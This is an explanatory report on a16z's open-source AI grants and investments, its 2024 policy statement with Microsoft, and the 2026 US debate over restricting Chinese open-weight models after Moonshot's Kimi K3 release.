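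The Chatbot Arena team became the company LMArena, which said when it relaunched its site that it had started as a research project under Berkeley and LMSys. In May 2025, a16z and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's portfolio, led a $100 million funding round that valued LMArena at $600 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Group Behind Chatbot Arena Raises Funds for $600 Million Startup* (2025). In January 2026, LMArena raised another $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation, and a16z took part again, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company.

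That same month, the leaders of vLLM launched Inferact with $150 million (SiliconANGLE, 2026). a16z led the round. *Investing in Inferact* (Bornstein, Cui and Raghuram, 2026) says that the vLLM team had received the programme's first grant and held its first meetup in a16z's office.

The exception is SGLang. Sheng now runs RadixArk, a company built around SGLang, while Zheng works at Meta, according to the speaker list for SGLang's 2026 summit. RadixArk raised $100 million in May 2026 at a valuation of $400 million. Accel led the round, and RadixArk did not list a16z among the funds taking part. So a grant doesn't guarantee a16z a stake in the recipient's next venture.

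The grant programme is only partly charity, because it is also a way for a16z to find investments. It introduces the firm to promising founders early, which may be worth more to a venture capitalist than a small stake. This doesn't break the terms of the grants. Hartford's remark about the dinner suggests that a16z was fairly open about hoping for startups, and Sequoia, another venture firm, runs a similar fellowship.

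The investments bring complications that the grants didn't. LMArena ranks the models of xAI, in which a16z also has a stake. a16z partner Anjney Midha argues in Midha (2025), *Investing in LMArena*, that no company will rely on AI systems "evaluated by their own creators", and he lists staying neutral under commercial pressure as one of LMArena's challenges. He mentions that xAI tests its models there but not that a16z has invested in xAI. This doesn't show that the rankings are biased. But the Chatbot Arena team, which now has investors to satisfy, once hesitated to accept anything beyond free credits from model developers because it feared for its independence.

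Inferact has to make money from software it gives away. Bornstein and colleagues say that the company's main goal for the foreseeable future is to support the free version of vLLM, and that it will work with the companies already selling inference services, "not competing against them". But SiliconANGLE took a founder's blog post as a hint that Inferact would sell its own hosted version. If it does, it seems hard for it to avoid competing with those companies to some extent.

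### How much credit the grants deserve

Several of the funded projects became widely used. In January 2026, a16z said that vLLM was running on more than 400,000 GPUs at any moment and had more than 2,000 contributors. LMArena reported 50 million votes in the months after its first funding round.

a16z mostly chose projects that were already succeeding. The vLLM team started work in 2022 and released its code in June 2023, two months before its grant. LMSys opened Chatbot Arena seven months before receiving its grant. Backing proven projects is sensible, but it makes the grants' effect hard to judge, because these projects would probably have grown anyway.

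Sequoia also supported vLLM and Chatbot Arena, making leaders of both projects fellows in 2024, and ZhenFund donated to vLLM. Balkansky and Reeder report that each test of a change to vLLM cost about $10. With so many contributors, the project soon outgrew academic funding, grants and donations. Bornstein and Radovanovic had wanted to help developers maintain their work in the long run, but vLLM's grant seems to have supported the project only until it could raise venture capital.

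A modest sum can make more difference to someone working alone. In a note titled *Acknowledge a16z support*, the developer known as oobabooga wrote that the "generous grant" would allow more time for the project. The project was still active in March 2026, when it had 46,351 GitHub stars, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. It too predates the grant, by eight months.

The clearest case of work that depended on a grant is Hartford's Dolphin, an open version of Microsoft's Orca model. Hartford said a16z paid for the computing needed to complete it. Dolphin is one of the uncensored models that drew the most criticism.

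## What did the 2024 statement with Microsoft ask for, and did the alliance last?

In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz were campaigning against the political power of large technology companies. Less than four months later, they signed a policy statement with Microsoft.

Andreessen and Horowitz's Little Tech Agenda describes how a startup succeeds and then lobbies for laws that block newer startups. They write that such companies want to "strangle startup competition in the cradle". They promised to support politicians who supported Little Tech and oppose those who opposed it, regardless of their party or their other views.

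On 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, issued joint policy proposals with the two founders of a16z. They did so even though Microsoft was a long-established technology company and, as OpenAI's closest partner, had a large stake in closed models. In *AI for Startups*, Horowitz, Smith and colleagues (2024) admit that their firms "might not agree on everything" but argue that Little Tech and Big Tech can work together on policy.

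### The seven policy ideas

The four men ask for the following:

1. Regulation should help American technology companies succeed, focus on misuse and have benefits that outweigh its costs.
2. Developers should be free to choose between open and closed models, and to decide how to distribute their own.
3. Regulators should protect open source.
4. Governments should release data into "open data commons", shared pools that startups can easily use.
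5. Copyright law should not stop machines from learning from published works.
6. The US government should invest in AI and change how it buys technology so that more startups can sell to it.
7. Public money should pay for digital literacy and for training workers.

The 2024 statement asks for "a regulatory framework that protects open source", on the grounds that startups can adapt open models cheaply and many people can check them for vulnerabilities. It doesn't explain what protection means, which could be a full exemption from AI rules, lighter duties for small developers, or just a promise not to ban anything. Andreessen's 2023 essay left much less room for interpretation, because it asked for no regulatory barriers to open source at all. A legislator who required safety tests for only the few most capable open models could reasonably claim to have followed the 2024 statement, but not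 the essay.

The statement also says regulators should permit both open and closed models and "not tilt the playing field to advantage any one platform". This protects open models from a rule that singles them out but gives them no privileges. The line about distribution may be the most useful to open-weight developers. Posting weights for download is a way of distributing a model, so a government that accepted developers' freedom to choose how to distribute their models would find it hard to forbid the practice.

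The passage on misuse is close to what Andreessen told the Senate in 2023. The statement says laws should "focus on the risk of bad actors misusing AI" and "aim to avoid" new barriers to starting and growing a business. Both phrases are softer than his, though. A law that focuses on misuse can still put some duties on developers.

The effect of the cost-benefit test depends on what officials can measure. Suppose a testing rule costs developers $100 million a year and might prevent an attack that would do $100 billion of damage (both figures are invented). The rule pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of the attack by more than 0.1 percentage points, since 100 million ÷ 100 billion = 0.001. Nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of something that has never happened. The burden on startups is easier to measure, and the signatories ask policymakers to count it, but they give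 no advice on handling benefits that are large but very uncertain. So in practice the test would probably favour leaving the most capable models alone, even though a rule could pass it in principle.

In his 2023 plan, Andreessen had also said that startups should get no help from the state. But in the joint statement, he and the three other signatories asked for public data, public investment and easier government contracts. Perhaps this was Microsoft's influence, or perhaps he had changed his mind, but we can't tell which from a text that four people signed.

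### The "right to learn"

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copyrighted. The signatories argue that copyright exists to spread knowledge, that people are allowed to learn from the books they read, and that the law shouldn't prevent machines from using data "to learn in the same way as people".

Microsoft had an immediate reason to care because The New York Times had sued it and OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on the newspaper's articles.

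The comparison with human readers is weaker than it looks. Copyright already leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use, so that part of the request changes nothing. A person can read a library book without copying it, but a developer normally has to copy whole works to train on them, and the legal dispute is over whether the law permits those copies.

A better argument for the right to learn is that it would help startups compete. If every developer had to buy licences for training data, Microsoft could afford them but most startups could not. A clear rule might also encourage developers of open models to publish their training data. While the law is unsettled, they have a good reason not to, because publishing it shows copyright owners exactly what they used.

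### Whose interests it served

In *Dispatch 001*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called the statement "largely vanilla" and thought it sounded like Andreessen "watered down by a bunch of lawyers". Its strong support for open source caught his attention because of who was offering it. Microsoft's own models were closed, as were those of many startups a16z had invested in, including OpenAI and xAI. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, whose Llama models didn't meet the Open Source Initiative's new definition of open-source AI.

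Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt made a broader complaint in June 2026. He wrote that the talk of Little Tech had always seemed insincere because Meta was "the most anti-little tech company around".

Both firms stood to gain from the proposals. Microsoft could go on selling closed models, and the right to learn would have helped it in court. It also wanted startups as customers. The statement presents Microsoft's data centres as a platform for everyone else to build on, which only a company of its size can afford. For a16z, the gain was that the startups it partly owns would have got cheap models, free data and government contracts.

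That doesn't make the proposals bad, since a large company and its small customers can want the same thing for good reasons. The statement also helped supporters of open models in a way that another Andreessen essay would not have. He had warned that big companies would use safety rules to shut out open source. Microsoft, one of the biggest, had now asked regulators to protect it, and anyone could hold the company to that request.

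But the statement created no joint organisation and committed neither firm to publishing a model or spending any money, so "alliance" overstates it. The more important question was whether Microsoft would still defend open models once a government seriously considered restricting them, as one did in July 2026.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days later, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that the administration was showing signs it might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

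The Commerce Department had drafted rules against Chinese open models as early as the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's summary of the Axios report. The options included sanctions, security warnings, and an executive order that would make American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. Kimi K3 and White House staff changes gave supporters of restrictions another chance.

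One proposal was to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. By June 2026, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). A listing would have effectively barred American companies from using the models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). That may overstate the effect, because Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, was already on the list, and American researchers at Epoch AI were still able to run its GLM-5.3 in October 2026.

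The administration's public complaint was about distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. The administration also said it supported open-weight models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described this distinction as a possible basis for acting against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

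### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, almost 21 months after their joint statement, a16z and Microsoft were among 25 companies and organisations that published an open letter against restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, names Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia as leaders of the coalition, and notes that the companies never mention China and that wider use of open models would help Nvidia sell chips.

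The signatories write about "open weights" where the 2024 statement had "open-source AI", which is more accurate. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they make four main arguments:

- Startups, universities and public institutions can build on a strong model without training one or paying top prices for every task.
- Competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers lowers prices and keeps the gains from AI out of a few hands.
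- Customers keep control of their data and don't depend on a single supplier.
- Many outsiders can test an open model and help to fix it, while a few closed models would be "single points of failure".

They also admit, as the 2024 statement does not, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them on release and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that prohibition would still be the wrong response, since defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. This is a fair reply to someone who wants to ban open weights, but a weak one to someone who wants to test a model before its release, because the admitted risks are the best reason for testing.

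The signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions", expand access to computing, and invest in shared datasets and testing tools. The word "premature" lets a company sign and still support restrictions later, which may explain how quickly the list grew. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported on the first day that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend.

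Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 organisations that had signed by 3 August. They include several a16z grant recipients and organisations that grew out of the grants: LMSYS, SkyPilot, Open WebUI, Inferact and RadixArk. Mozilla and Nathan Lambert's Interconnects, two of the better-informed observers of open models, also signed.

Andreessen himself is largely absent from the dispute. He signed the 2024 statement by name, but the firm signed the letter. Ben Horowitz gave his own views on the dispute in an interview that a16z published. Andreessen doesn't appear to have explained publicly how he would weigh his opposition to barriers against his fear of Chinese dominance in this case.

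### Is distillation theft?

Only the letter's defence of distillation surprised Willison. The signatories describe distillation as a common way to improve and test models, and part of a long tradition of learning from existing technology. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but want narrow legal and commercial remedies.

This extends the 2024 "right to learn" from books to other models. Several closed developers are in an awkward position because they trained on other people's writing without asking and now object when others train on their models' output. Supporters of open models also have an interest in protecting distillation, since some of those models, such as LMSYS's Vicuna, depended on it.

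Governments can punish fraudulent access to a model without outlawing the technique of training on its outputs, though the letter doesn't make this distinction. Two House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. A ban on such access is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing, which tempts officials to target the finished model and its American users instead. Advocates of open models told Axios they feared this, because such a policy could also affect models whose developers had copied nobody.

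### The case for restrictions

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of those two committees, make the fullest case for action in a joint report from November 2026, which followed a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which small carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that a model would be harder to remove because companies can modify it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

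They also expect dependence on Chinese models to become expensive. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. This explains China's leverage better than a vague fear of Chinese software does, though the leverage applies mainly to future models, since a company can keep running the weights it already has.

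The chairmen also describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The break-ins were a serious harm from an open model, but banning American businesses from using DeepSeek wouldn't have stopped the attacker.

Opponents of a ban also worried about dependence. Newcomer reported that more than 200 startups and investors formed a "Little Tech Alliance" to write to the administration opposing it. According to Techdirt (2026), restrictions on open-weight models would "guarantee that the wider open ecosystem gets built on non-American tools". That is likely if the restrictions cover American models. If they cover only Chinese ones, American developers might gain customers at home while users abroad kept using Kimi.

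### Anthropic's position

By the end of July, Anthropic was the only leading American developer that had declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Three days after the letter, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

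Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than America has, and use it for military superiority or repression. Whether that government publishes the weights is irrelevant. His second fear is that someone will use a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, and here he does think open models are potentially riskier. A ban on their use by American businesses would help with neither, he argues, because the people who would do such things are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants three other measures:

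- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China
- a crackdown on distillation on an industrial scale
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed

He agrees with much of the letter, including its call for targeted remedies for distillation, but disagrees that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years even if all went well.

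The real disagreement between Amodei and Andreessen is over compulsory testing, because Andreessen wants development left unregulated. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails, but there isn't much point in compulsory tests unless failing can stop a release. His proposal could therefore end in a ban on publishing particular models, though only after evidence that they are dangerous. He also says that testing would have to be global to be effective, with China taking part, which he thinks may be possible, though it is a lot to ask.

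Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, suspect regulatory capture, and all three measures would hinder Anthropic's cheapest competitors. But a simple ban on Chinese models would have hindered them more directly, and Amodei argued against one.

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, a similar proposal from outside the industry, recommends requiring any model, Chinese or American, to pass safety tests before it can enter the US market. This would influence which models American companies use, but like a ban, it would do little about a criminal who downloads the weights from a server abroad.

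### What the government had decided by December 2026

The administration had not banned Chinese open-weight models. In August it published a voluntary framework for frontier AI that excluded open models, which shifted attention to what it would do about the Chinese ones. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

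In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". "Declined" is a little strong, since officials kept looking for other ways to discourage the models. Zhou (2026) pointed out in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October, officials had neither put more Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation nor issued a general policy on it. Zhou describes a mix of narrower measures instead, including limits on what government bodies may buy.

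The clearest action came in November, with new rules that restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rules are closer to what Anthropic had asked for than to a ban on models, and they leave American developers free to publish weights.

Later that month, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make American companies publicly disclose when they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to post on its website that its customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage companies from using Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support, according to the report, which AsiaOne carried as *Trump administration weighs forcing US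 firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). One of the government's own websites had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.
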